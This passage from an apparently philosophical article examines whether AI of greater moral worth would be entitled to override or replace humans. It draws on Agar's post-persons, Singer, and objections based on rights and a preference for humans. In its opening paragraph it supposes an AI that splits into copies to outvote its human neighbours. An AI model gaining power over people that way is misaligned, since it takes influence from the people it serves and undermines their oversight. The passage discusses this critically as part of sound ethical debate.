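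Unlike enhanced humans, AI also raises the problem of how to count individuals. Eschwitz imagines a "fission-fusion monster" that can split into a hundred copies and later merge again. If each person counts once, it is unclear whether this being should count once, a hundred times or something in between. If it split just before an election, giving each copy a vote would let it outvote its human neighbours, even though no copy had a higher status than they did. An AI could therefore gain priority over people without ranking above them in intelligence or worth.

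### Whether greater worth would settle a conflict

Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3 without further assumptions. Most people think it wrong for a surgeon to kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others, although five lives are presumably worth more than one. If people have rights against being used in this way, an AI of greater worth wouldn't be entitled to take whatever it needed from them.

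Agar doubts that these rights would last. Today we may not sacrifice one person just to bring great benefits to others, even in medical research. This might be because people can reason, which would still be true after post-persons arrived, or because no one ranks above them, which would no longer be true. Agar thinks the second explanation is more likely, because people experiment on monkeys for the sake of humans. They also wouldn't put a monkey ahead of a human patient on the waiting list for an expensive Parkinson's treatment, even if research on monkeys had made the treatment possible. He expects post-persons to treat us the same way, and thinks they would be right to do so.

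This prediction assumes that our treatment of monkeys is justified, which Singer denies. Someone who thinks the experiments are wrong can't use them to show what superior beings would be entitled to do to us. Post-persons might be much kinder than we are as well as cleverer, and people could end up better off.

Agar himself concludes that nobody should create post-persons. Their needs would come before ours once they existed, but we have no duty to bring them into existence. He doesn't claim to be certain that post-persons are possible, but he thinks a moderate chance of a very bad outcome is reason enough to prevent it, as with climate change. The same reasoning applies to AI, so someone who accepts steps 1 to 3 can still oppose building AI that would outrank people. The argument therefore doesn't show that humanity should make way for a successor.

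A different objection to step 4 is that people may favour their own kind. *Why I am not a successionist* accepts that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required biological humans. Its opposition to replacing humanity rests instead on a preference for humans, like the one people have for their families. Such a preference needs limits, since racists have also appealed to a preference for their own kind. Parents may rescue their own child before a stranger's, but may not kill the stranger's child for its organs. Within similar limits, people could refuse to be replaced by AI, however intelligent it was, but they would have no excuse for cruelty to an AI that could suffer.
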